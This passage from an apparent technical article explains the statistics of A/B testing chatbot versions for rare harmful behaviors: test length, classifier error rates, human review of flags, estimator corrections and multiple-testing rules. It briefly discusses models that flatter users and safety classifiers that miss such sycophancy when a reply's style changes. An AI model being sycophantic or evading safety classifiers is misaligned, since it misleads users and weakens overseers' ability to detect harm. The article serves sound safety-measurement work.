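If a harmful behavior appears only after a month of use with the new version, the rate ratio in a two-week test is 1, regardless of how many users the test includes.

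*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analyzed 185 reports of mental health harm that people linked to chatbots. Among the reports that gave durations, the median was 12 months for chatbot use and four months for symptoms. Microsoft's Copilot tests, by comparison, ran for five to 14 days. The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to submit them, so they don't show that chatbots caused the harm. The 12 months may also include a long period of ordinary use, so it doesn't measure how long the harm took to develop. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a two-week test is long enough to detect such harm.

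Phang and colleagues' data suggest that most people's chatbot use doesn't become more troubling over time. They followed heavy users of voice mode for up to three months, and the share of conversations with emotional cues mostly stayed flat or fell. It rose for a small minority, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in those users' lives explained the rise.

Memory can delay the effect of a new version, because users in both arms start the test with histories and stored memories that the old version helped create. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues suggest analyzing new users separately when old habits may distort a result. New chatbot users would have no history with the old version, but they also wouldn't yet have the long histories in which some problems may develop. Before release, OpenAI separately tests a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to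 fail on them.

Memory can also carry the effects of one test into the next. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues describe a 47-day test after which the difference between the arms lasted about three weeks. In another of their examples, users who had encountered a serious bug had not fully recovered after three months. Assigning users afresh for every test fixes this by spreading those with leftover effects over both arms.

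To catch slow harms, a company can keep a small control group on the old version for months after the launch. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, warns that survivorship bias can distort such tests. If the people whom a chatbot harms most stop using it, the remaining users look healthier than the original group. Counting everyone originally assigned keeps those who left in the denominator, but the company still can't see what happens to them afterward.

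### Why users' past behavior helps so little

For common metrics, companies can often shrink a test with CUPED (controlled experiments using pre-experiment data), a method that Alex Deng and other Microsoft researchers introduced in 2013. It uses each user's behavior before the test to remove some of the noise. Let Y be a user's outcome during the test and X a measure of the same user from before it. The two arms differ in X only by chance, so the company can correct for that difference without biasing the result. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) writes the corrected average of an arm as Ȳ − θ(X̄ − μ), where μ is the average of X over both arms. Treating μ as fixed, its variance is

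Var(Ȳ) + θ²Var(X̄) − 2θCov(Ȳ, X̄)

This is smallest when θ = Cov(Ȳ, X̄) / Var(X̄). Substituting that value gives

Var(Ȳ) − Cov(Ȳ, X̄)² / Var(X̄) = Var(Ȳ) × (1 − correlation²)

If users' conversation counts for last month and this month have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for last month's count leaves 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the variance, so the company needs about half as many users.

For a rare yes-or-no outcome, the correlation between a user's past and current results is low even when a past case greatly raises the user's risk. Suppose a behavior affects 0.1% of users each month, and 20% of those affected in one month are affected again in the next. Their risk is 200 times the average, but the correlation is only about 0.2, and CUPED reduces the required sample by 4%. Even if the company knew that all the cases would occur among a particular tenth of its users, the saving would be under 1%,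 because only 1% of that group would be affected and the company couldn't predict which users they would be.

*Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many tests have no useful data from before the test, and uses trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values. This method is unsuitable for detecting rare behaviors, because trimming the top 1% of users would remove every case of a behavior that affects 0.1% of them.

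CUPED could help more if the company counts cases per user and the same few people produce most of them every month. A user with 16 cases last month might well have about as many this month, and the correction would then remove much of the noise that comes from randomly assigning that user to one arm. The company would first have to label those users' conversations from before the test too.

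## How classifier errors reduce power

The calculations so far assume that every conversation is labeled correctly. People can't read millions of conversations, so companies use a classifier to label them, now often a language model with written instructions. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Even a specificity of 99.9% can make the required test about 12 times as large when the behavior occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations.

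### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let p be the true rate of the behavior. The classifier correctly flags some of the true cases, which make up a share p of all conversations, and wrongly flags some of the rest. The share of conversations that it flags is therefore

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations, and the classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity in both arms. The observed rates are

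control: 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 = 0.00108, or 0.108%

treatment: 0.8 × 0.0002 + 0.001 × 0.9998 = 0.00116, or 0.116%

About 7% of the flags in the control arm are correct (0.00008 out of 0.00108), so doubling the true rate raises the observed rate by only 7%. Putting the observed rates into the sample-size formula gives 2.75 million conversations per arm, compared with 235,000 for perfect labels.

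With 235,000 conversations per arm, the classifier is expected to flag about 19 true cases in the control arm and 38 in the treatment arm, along with about 235 harmless conversations in each. Chance alone will often make the two false positive counts differ by 20 or more, which is as large as the real difference in true cases. These classifier errors reduce the test's power from 80% to about 13%.

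### Why specificity matters most

The table varies the two error rates for the same doubling.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of control flags that are real | Conversations needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 235,000 |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 294,000 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 471,000 |
| 80% | 99.99% | 44% | 540,000 |
| 50% | 99.99% | 33% | 1.1 million |
| 100% | 99.9% | 9% | 1.8 million |
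| 80% | 99.9% | 7% | 2.75 million |
| 80% | 99% | 0.8% | 25 million |

If the classifier misses a fifth of the true cases, the test must be a quarter larger to keep the same power. If it misses none but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, the test must be almost eight times as large, because there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every true case. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the rules. If 0.1% of views go to such posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

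False positives also make the required sample size grow faster as a behavior gets rarer. When most flags are false, a behavior that is ten times as rare needs a test about 100 times as large, rather than ten times, because the real difference between arms shrinks while the noise from false positives stays the same. To detect a doubling from one in 100,000, a test using the example classifier would need about 250 million conversations per arm, instead of the 2.4 million needed with a perfect classifier.

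Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also flags more harmless conversations. OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are true cases) and recall (sensitivity), and accepts some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

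The best threshold depends on the purpose. A company that wants to find users in crisis has good reason to accept false positives. A stricter threshold may be better for comparing two versions. If raising the threshold cut sensitivity from 80% to 50% but cut false positives from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the test would need 1.1 million conversations per arm instead of 2.75 million.

Very high specificity is possible for some behaviors. The labeled ChatGPT traffic described earlier contained praise or assistance for extremist causes in 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 turns. False positives would have added to that figure, so the grader can't have produced more than a few per 100,000 turns.

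### Errors that differ between the arms

If the classifier has the same error rates in both arms, the formula for the observed rate gives

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If the classifier has the same error rates in both arms, its errors can cause the test to miss a real change, but they don't make false alarms more likely. When the true difference is zero, the expected observed difference is also zero, so the test still gives a false alarm only 5% of the time.

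Unequal classifier errors can create a false difference between versions or hide a real one. Suppose the new version leaves the true rate at one in 10,000, but its replies cause the classifier to flag 0.108% of harmless conversations instead of 0.100%. The observed rate rises from 0.108% to 0.116%, just as it would if the harm had doubled. If the harm did double while false positives fell to 0.092%, the observed rate would not change. A larger test doesn't fix this, and an A/A test wouldn't reveal it, because the classifier makes the same errors in both arms of an A/A test.

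A new version often writes in a different style, which can change a classifier's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite chatbot replies as lists, news reports or stories, which had almost no effect on how people judged their safety. In the storytelling style, the share of unsafe replies that three safety classifiers missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points. A fourth classifier's false-positive rate rose by 6 points, which is 60 times the false-positive rate in the running example. Lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), adding an apologetic opening to a reply shifted the preferences of nine of 11 language-model judges by more than two percentage points when they compared replies for safety. Both papers used test sets instead of ordinary traffic, so the shifts may differ in size in an A/B test.

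Classifiers can also do worse on a model they were not built for. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user expressed the opposite preference without an argument. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if the model switched sides. They trained detectors on the 290,460 labeled replies they collected this way.

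The main measure of accuracy was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a sycophantic reply higher than a non-sycophantic one. Guessing gives 50%. One type of detector averaged 66.7% on new topics when the replies came from the family of models it had been trained on, but only 59.5% on other families. The second figure is more realistic for a company about to test a new model. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest GPT model in the study, every detector did little better than guessing. Training on nine open models together raised the AUROC on GPT models to about 79%.

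The detectors had a harder task than a company's classifier would, because they saw the reply but not the user's message. But even an AUROC of 79% is far too low for rare behaviors. If the scores of the two kinds of reply follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 3% of cases when set to 99.9% specificity. Under the same assumption, the classifier in the running example would have an AUROC of 99.7%. Jiang and colleagues also found that sycophancy was harder to detect in models that showed it less often, possibly because those models flatter in less formulaic ways. A version that flattered more subtly might therefore be flagged less often while being just as sycophantic.

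### Having people read the flagged conversations

When the behavior is rare, the most efficient remedy is to have people read every flagged conversation in both arms and count only the cases they confirm. If their judgments are correct, this removes all the false positives, and the test needs 294,000 conversations per arm (the table's row for 80% sensitivity and perfect specificity). The classifier would flag about 320 of these in the control arm and 340 in the treatment arm. Reading those 660 conversations improves the test as much as running the classifier on almost 2.5 million more conversations per arm.

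Reviewers should get the conversations from both arms in random order, without being told which version wrote the replies. Using a second language model as the reviewer is cheaper but riskier. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and a GPT-4o judge rated the same conversations, and in their most common disagreement the judge's rating was high potential for harm while the clinician's was best practice. The judge gave almost identical ratings across five runs, so rerunning it would mostly reproduce its errors.

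Reading the flagged cases doesn't recover the ones the classifier missed. If sensitivity is 80% in both arms, the missed cases don't change the rate ratio, because both counts are 20% too low. But if the new version's style reduced sensitivity to 56%, a fall as large as the worst one in *Know Thy Judge*, a true doubling of the rate would look like a 40% increase.

To check for this, the company can also have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations from each arm. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, used a similar design. The researchers examined every report that a text search flagged and a large random sample of the rest.

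For rare behaviors, a sample of unflagged conversations can reveal only gross classifier failures. In the running example, the control arm has about two missed cases per 100,000 unflagged conversations, so a sample of 1,000 would contain one only about 2% of the time. If it contained none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of missed cases at 300 per 100,000, or 30 times the base rate. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to review equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but they still struggled to reach their target of 100 verified cases, and their estimates of sensitivity were very uncertain.

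Reviewers may also overlook the few true cases in the sample. People miss a larger share of true cases when such cases are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) recommends adjusting the share of true cases among the items labelers get feedback on, and asking labelers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

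A cheaper check is to provoke bad replies from both versions with difficult prompts, have people confirm them, and measure what share the classifier flags. With 200 confirmed bad replies per version, the company could measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 6 percentage points. The provoked replies may be more blatant than those in real traffic, but a large difference in sensitivity between the versions would still suggest that it may differ in real traffic too.

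### Correcting the rate statistically

If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can solve the formula for the observed rate to find the true one. This gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the control arm, this gives (0.00108 − 0.001) / 0.799 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The correction removes the bias but adds no power. When the error rates are known and equal in both arms, it divides the difference between the arms and the standard error of that difference by the same number, so the test still needs 2.75 million conversations per arm.

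In practice, the company has to estimate the error rates from conversations that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance for a test with n conversations, m labeled true cases and r labeled non-cases. Writing q for the observed rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is

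[ q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Because p is tiny, the sensitivity term is negligible next to the specificity term. With 10,000 labeled non-cases, uncertainty about specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.04%, four times the rate itself. The best way to split a labeling budget in this example is to label about 790 non-cases for every true case. Dobi and colleagues likewise base the size of their validation samples on the number of non-cases they need.

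An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much this uncertainty can reduce precision. Of 225 pregnant participants in a health study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The data on the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The company runs the classifier on all conversations and has people label a random sample of them. It then subtracts the classifier's average error in the sample from the observed rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. A later version,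 PPI++, starts from the rate in the human-labeled sample and uses the classifier only to adjust it:

rate = human rate in sample + λ × (classifier rate in all other conversations − classifier rate in sample)

The company chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a poor classifier gets little weight. In the running example, the best λ for the control arm is about 0.07.

The next table applies the published variance formulas to the doubling from one in 10,000. Except in the last row, people label a random sample of conversations in each arm, and the classifier labels an unlimited number of others at no cost.

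| Method | Conversations people must read per arm |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates estimated in each arm | 2.5 million |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6 million |
| Human labels alone | 235,000 |
| PPI++ | 213,000 |
| Reading every flag among 294,000 conversations | about 330 |

For a behavior this rare, the first two methods are much worse than ignoring the classifier, because they require measuring its false positives from a random sample. PPI++ avoids this but reduces the reading by only about 9%. With perfect specificity and the same 80% sensitivity, it would reduce the reading by about 80%. Reading every flag takes so little work because it removes the false positives one by one, without the need to estimate how common they are. Unlike the other methods in the table, it relies on sensitivity being equal in both arms.

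Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a condition under which a corrected language-model judge has lower variance than the same number of human labels used alone. None of the seven judges they tested on one benchmark of human preferences met this condition, although a judge did on an easier benchmark. The judge's advantage is greatest when the rate being measured is near 50%. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a judge with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity above about 99.995% to meet the condition.

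Lee and colleagues still favor the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same, while prediction-powered inference gives biased results if the behavior is more or less common in the labeled sample than in the test. If the error rates do stay the same, a company could measure them once and reuse them for every new model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which judge errors reversed the apparent result. Two language-model judges graded answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers. One judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.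 Estimating the error rates separately for each model widened the interval to about −64 to +53 points, so it no longer excluded zero. PPI++ correctly estimated that Gemma was more accurate but overestimated the gap.

These judges were far less accurate than a good safety classifier, and correct answers are not rare, so the errors won't be the same size when a safety classifier measures a rare behavior. The same mechanism still applies, because an A/B test of a new model also compares two sources of text. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion if they differ between models.

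Shared calibration is safer when a test changes only which existing items people see. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* by Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), Pinterest divides its classifier's scores into ranges and uses labeled posts to estimate the share of each range that belongs to a category. It applies those shares to about 100 experiments a day. In a test that changed only a menu icon, the method correctly found no significant change. In a test that filtered out high-scoring posts, it estimated a 27% fall in one category, while a language model that labeled samples from each arm gave an estimate of 19%. A Pinterest post gets the same score in both arms, but a new chatbot version writes new replies, and the share of replies scored 0.8 that belong to the category may differ between versions.

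### When experts disagree about the true label

All these remedies rely on human labels being correct. But OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. If every reply had a correct label and each clinician independently got 15% of them wrong, they would agree about 75% of the time.

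Errors of that size would undo much of the benefit of reading the flags. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 15% of the false flags and rejected 15% of the true cases, they would confirm about 64 flags in the control arm and 84 in the treatment arm, with 294,000 conversations per arm. Without those errors, they would confirm 24 and 47. The test's power would fall from 80% to about 37%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI's clinicians judged difficult cases and many false flags are probably easy to dismiss. At Pinterest, however, Dobi and colleagues found that false positives were usually posts that came close to violating the policy, and rarely harmless ones.

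If the errors were independent, a majority vote among several reviewers would remove most of them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that experts can disagree systematically. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight scales after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Depending on the scale, only 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts or reinforce hallucinations than about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

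One scale measured how clear a reply made the chatbot's limits. Of the replies that one psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5, another scored 96% as 2. The stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More ratings wouldn't settle that difference, and averaging the two scores would reflect a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

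The study had only three raters, and the statistic it used gives low values when the replies are similar in quality. Concrete criteria may also help raters agree. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement between people who used criteria written with psychologists and psychiatrists to rate replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Those raters were not clinical experts, so they may have agreed because they followed the same written rules. Such agreement makes the count more reliable but doesn't prove that the rules describe good care.

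In an A/B test, a label is true only under a stated standard, which the company should write down before the test. The same reviewers should label both arms, so that a strict reviewer is strict with both versions. Using the same reviewers doesn't guarantee equal errors in the two arms, because disagreement in Jafari and colleagues' study varied by model. On the scale for the chatbot's limits, disagreement was greatest for replies from GPT-5.

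The company can also calculate the rate ratio separately for each reviewer. If the new version is worse by every reviewer's standard, the decision doesn't depend on whose standard is right. If it is worse by only one reviewer's standard, and the difference between the reviewers' ratios is too large to be chance, more conversations won't resolve the disagreement, and the company has to decide which standard its chatbot should meet.

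## Testing many behaviors at once

A company that tests many behaviors will often get a false alarm, even if every label is correct. Suppose it tests 20 behaviors at the 5% level before a release, as many behaviors as Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT. If the new version changes nothing and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Half of false alarms are apparent improvements, which nobody needs to investigate. The chance of at least one apparent rise in an unwanted behavior is 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%.

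If the company repeats the 20 tests in each of five languages, a harmless update produces an average of 2.5 false alarms. The tests are rarely independent, because one reply can both reinforce a delusion and encourage emotional reliance. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it concentrates them in fewer updates.

### Three corrections

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 behaviors, a change counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The correction works however the behaviors are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances.

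*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives the same guarantee with a less strict rule. The company compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20. If it is at or below that threshold, the company compares the next smallest with 0.05/19, then the next with 0.05/18, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The divisor can shrink because a behavior that really changed can't cause a false alarm.

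Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, instead limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counted as zero when there are none. This share is the false discovery rate. To keep it at or below 5%, the company compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/20, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and reports every behavior with a p-value that small or smaller.

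The table shows the results of all three procedures on an invented list of 20 p-values. The seven smallest all come from apparent rises, and the other 13 are above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Procedures that report a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | all three |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | all three |
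| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.0110 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 | none |
| 7 | 0.0440 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.0175 | none |

Without a correction, the company would report seven changes. Bonferroni leaves two, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the procedure includes it because the fifth-smallest meets its limit.

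If the new version changes nothing, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore still limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% in that case. It becomes more lenient only when several behaviors have changed. Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial of two heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. With the Bonferroni correction, three differences were significant, in allergic reactions and bleeding. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095) was also significant.

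They recommend familywise control when a single error would make the overall conclusion wrong, and false discovery control for screening, where the main concern is having too many false leads to follow up. A release review is mostly screening. A drawback of false discovery control is that the evidence required for one behavior depends on the results for the others. In the table, unsafe self-harm advice, with a p-value of 0.012, would count as changed only because four other behaviors had smaller p-values.

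Benjamini and Hochberg's proof also assumes independent tests. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant that allows any correlation between tests to automated searches, in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behavior. Without a correction, the false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to 95%. The researchers then used half of each search's queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them with the variant. This lowered the rates to around the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average.

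### The cost in power

A stricter threshold also makes real changes harder to detect. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for a difference from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02. At 80% power, the multiplier in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to (3.02 + 0.84)² ≈ 14.9, so each test needs 1.9 times as many conversations. Detecting a doubling from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 takes 448,000 conversations per arm instead of 235,000.

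| Behaviors tested | Chance of any false alarm without a correction | Level for each test under Bonferroni | Sample needed for 80% power | Power with the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1× | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 1.5× | 59% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 1.9× | 41% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% | 2.4× | 25% |

Most of the cost comes from the first few behaviors. Going from 20 tests to 100 adds only a quarter to the sample.

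Holm's procedure recovers some power when several effects are large. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are zero, four are very large and two are moderate. The chance of detecting both moderate effects is 44% with Bonferroni and 57% with Holm's procedure. The gain is small when almost nothing has changed, and no correction can make up for a sample that is too small. In simulated comparisons of AI models with yes-or-no outcomes, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports power of 21.0% for Bonferroni, 21.9% for Holm and 26.0% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

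For rare behaviors, the company can sometimes use a smaller divisor. Suppose 12 of the 20 behaviors have at most eight cases each across both arms. Even if all eight were in the treatment arm, the coin-flip test would give a p-value of 0.0078, which is above 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Those 12 behaviors can't cause a false alarm at that level, so the company can divide by eight instead of 20. It then needs 1.6 times the sample instead of 1.9 times. To keep the guarantee, it must choose which behaviors to exclude using only their combined counts, not how the cases split between the arms.

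### Whether to correct safety metrics at all

Drug regulators have faced this question for decades. The European regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) calls correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when a large number of tests are used to flag potential risks. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017) repeats that advice. One reason not to correct is that doing so reduces power, which is already limited. According to guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, even later-phase trials generally lack the power to detect new side effects.

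Another argument against correcting for multiple tests is that a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. A few people may spend a day reading flagged conversations after a false alarm, whereas a miss can expose millions of users to a worse model. Suppose a company tests 1,000 updates for 20 behaviors, and 100 of the updates each double the rate of one behavior and change nothing else. Each test has 80% power to detect a doubling before any correction.

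| | Harmful updates detected | False rises to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80 | about 500 |
| Bonferroni | 41 | about 25 |

With the correction, the company runs about 12 fewer investigations for each additional harmful update it misses. That is a bad trade if the behavior is dangerous and investigations take little work.

Without a correction, however, 86% of the alarms in this example are false, and people who investigate one false alarm after another may stop taking alarms seriously. If alarms automatically block releases, they would also block 40% of harmless updates, including some that fix other problems.

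A reasonable compromise is to investigate alarms from the uncorrected tests but require stronger evidence before withdrawing the update. The company could retest only the flagged behaviors on new users, and withdraw the update if any of them rises significantly again. Only about one harmless update in 80 would fail both tests. However, if each test has 80% power to detect a real doubling, both would detect it only 64% of the time, so the company might prefer to act on the first alarm for the worst behaviors.

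A company that wants to announce that its new model is safer does need the correction, because with 20 behaviors to choose from, it could often find one that appeared to improve by chance. EMEA treats safety claims like claims that a drug works. It also says that p-values are of very limited value for side effects, because a substantial difference should raise concern depending on how serious the effect is, regardless of the p-value.

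### Decision rules with several kinds of metric

In a launch decision, the right correction for multiple tests depends on how the company combines the results. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe Spotify's rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. They consider two wrong decisions: launching a change that doesn't help, and rejecting one that does.

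| Type of metric | Condition for launching | Wrong decision that more metrics make likelier | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one is significantly better | Launching a useless change | Divide α by the number of success metrics |
| Guardrail | All are shown to be no worse by more than a set margin | Rejecting a good change | Keep α, but raise the power of each test |
| Deterioration | None is significantly worse | Rejecting a good change | Divide α by the number of these tests and quality checks |

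Each additional success metric gives a useless change another chance to look good, so tests of success metrics need a stricter significance level. A change must pass every guardrail metric, so adding more of them doesn't help a harmful change get through, but it does make a good change more likely to fail. If a company has ten independent guardrail metrics and each test has 80% power, a change that harms none of them passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time.

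The remedy is to divide β, the chance of a miss, among the tests. With G guardrail metrics and at least one success metric, each test needs a power of 1 − β/(G + 1). For ten guardrail metrics and 80% overall power, each test needs 98.2% power. At a one-sided 5% level, this takes about 2.3 times the sample needed for 80% power. Correcting α for the guardrail metrics is unnecessary and would increase the sample further.

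Schultzberg and colleagues simulated tests with five success metrics, five guardrail metrics, two further deterioration metrics and two quality checks. When the metrics were independent and the change was a real improvement, an uncorrected design led to a launch 26% of the time. Dividing the significance level α among all the tests raised this to 32%, and the full set of corrections raised it to 86%, largely because they required a larger sample. When the change had no effect, the fully corrected design led to a launch 4.2% of the time, within the 5% limit.

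Spotify also tests its success and guardrail metrics for deterioration, and it corrects these tests because any false alarm could stop a good change. But it sets no minimum power for detecting a deterioration. If a chatbot company counted unsafe self-harm replies only as a deterioration metric, a test with almost no cases would pass. If the company made the count a guardrail metric instead, it would have to show that the count hadn't worsened by more than a set margin, so too little data would prevent a launch. Schultzberg and colleagues say that a company can do this with any deterioration metric if it wants the higher standard, but that experimenters hesitate to use some metrics as guardrails because of the sample size required. They consider it a reasonable compromise to check a few important metrics only for deterioration, since experimenters then don't have to set a margin and the company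 still detects major declines.

### Recovering power

The easiest way to recover power is to test fewer behaviors. The FDA's guidance suggests naming a key outcome in advance. If a company names three behaviors before the test and divides α only among them, it needs 1.3 times the sample of a single test, instead of 1.9 times for all 20. It can still look at the other 17, but treats any change there as a lead to follow up.

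EMEA also accepts testing outcomes in ranked order. The company tests each outcome at the full 5% level, with no correction for multiple tests, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Ranking by severity works poorly for chatbots because the worst behaviors are often the rarest. With 100,000 turns per arm, a company could probably detect the rise in emotional reliance between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But if it ranked unsafe self-harm advice first, with about five expected cases in the control arm, it would usually have to stop before testing emotional reliance.

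Alternatively, the company can add several severe behaviors together and test the total. Suppose five behaviors each occur in two of every 100,000 conversations, never in the same one, and a new version doubles them all. Testing them separately with a Bonferroni correction takes about 1.75 million conversations per arm for 80% power on each. Testing the total, which doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, takes only 235,000 per arm for the same power.

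If only one of the five doubles, however, the total rises by 20%, and detecting that takes 4.3 million conversations per arm. Changes in opposite directions are even harder to detect. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the measured rate of replies that reinforce delusions rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000 turns, while unsafe self-harm assistance fell from 5.0 to 3.7. If those rates are accurate and no reply counts as both, the sum rose only from 8.5 to 8.9. An A/B test would need about 85 million turns per arm to detect that increase, compared with 2.4 million for the rise in delusion-reinforcing replies alone.

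A common behavior can also hide a change in a rare one. If the total included disallowed sexual content, at 88.7 per 100,000 turns, a doubling of delusion reinforcement would raise the total by less than 4%. So a combined count should contain behaviors of similar severity and frequency that are likely to change together, and the company should still look at each one separately.

### Sharing information across behaviors

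A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates a separate change for each behavior but fits all the estimates together. It assumes the changes come from a common distribution and uses the data to estimate their average and spread. It then pulls each behavior's estimate toward that average, most strongly when the behavior has few cases.

For example, let yⱼ be the logarithm of the measured rate ratio for behavior j, and sⱼ its standard error, which is about √(1/control cases + 1/treatment cases). If the true log ratios follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the model's estimate is

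wⱼ × yⱼ + (1 − wⱼ) × μ, where wⱼ = τ² / (τ² + sⱼ²)

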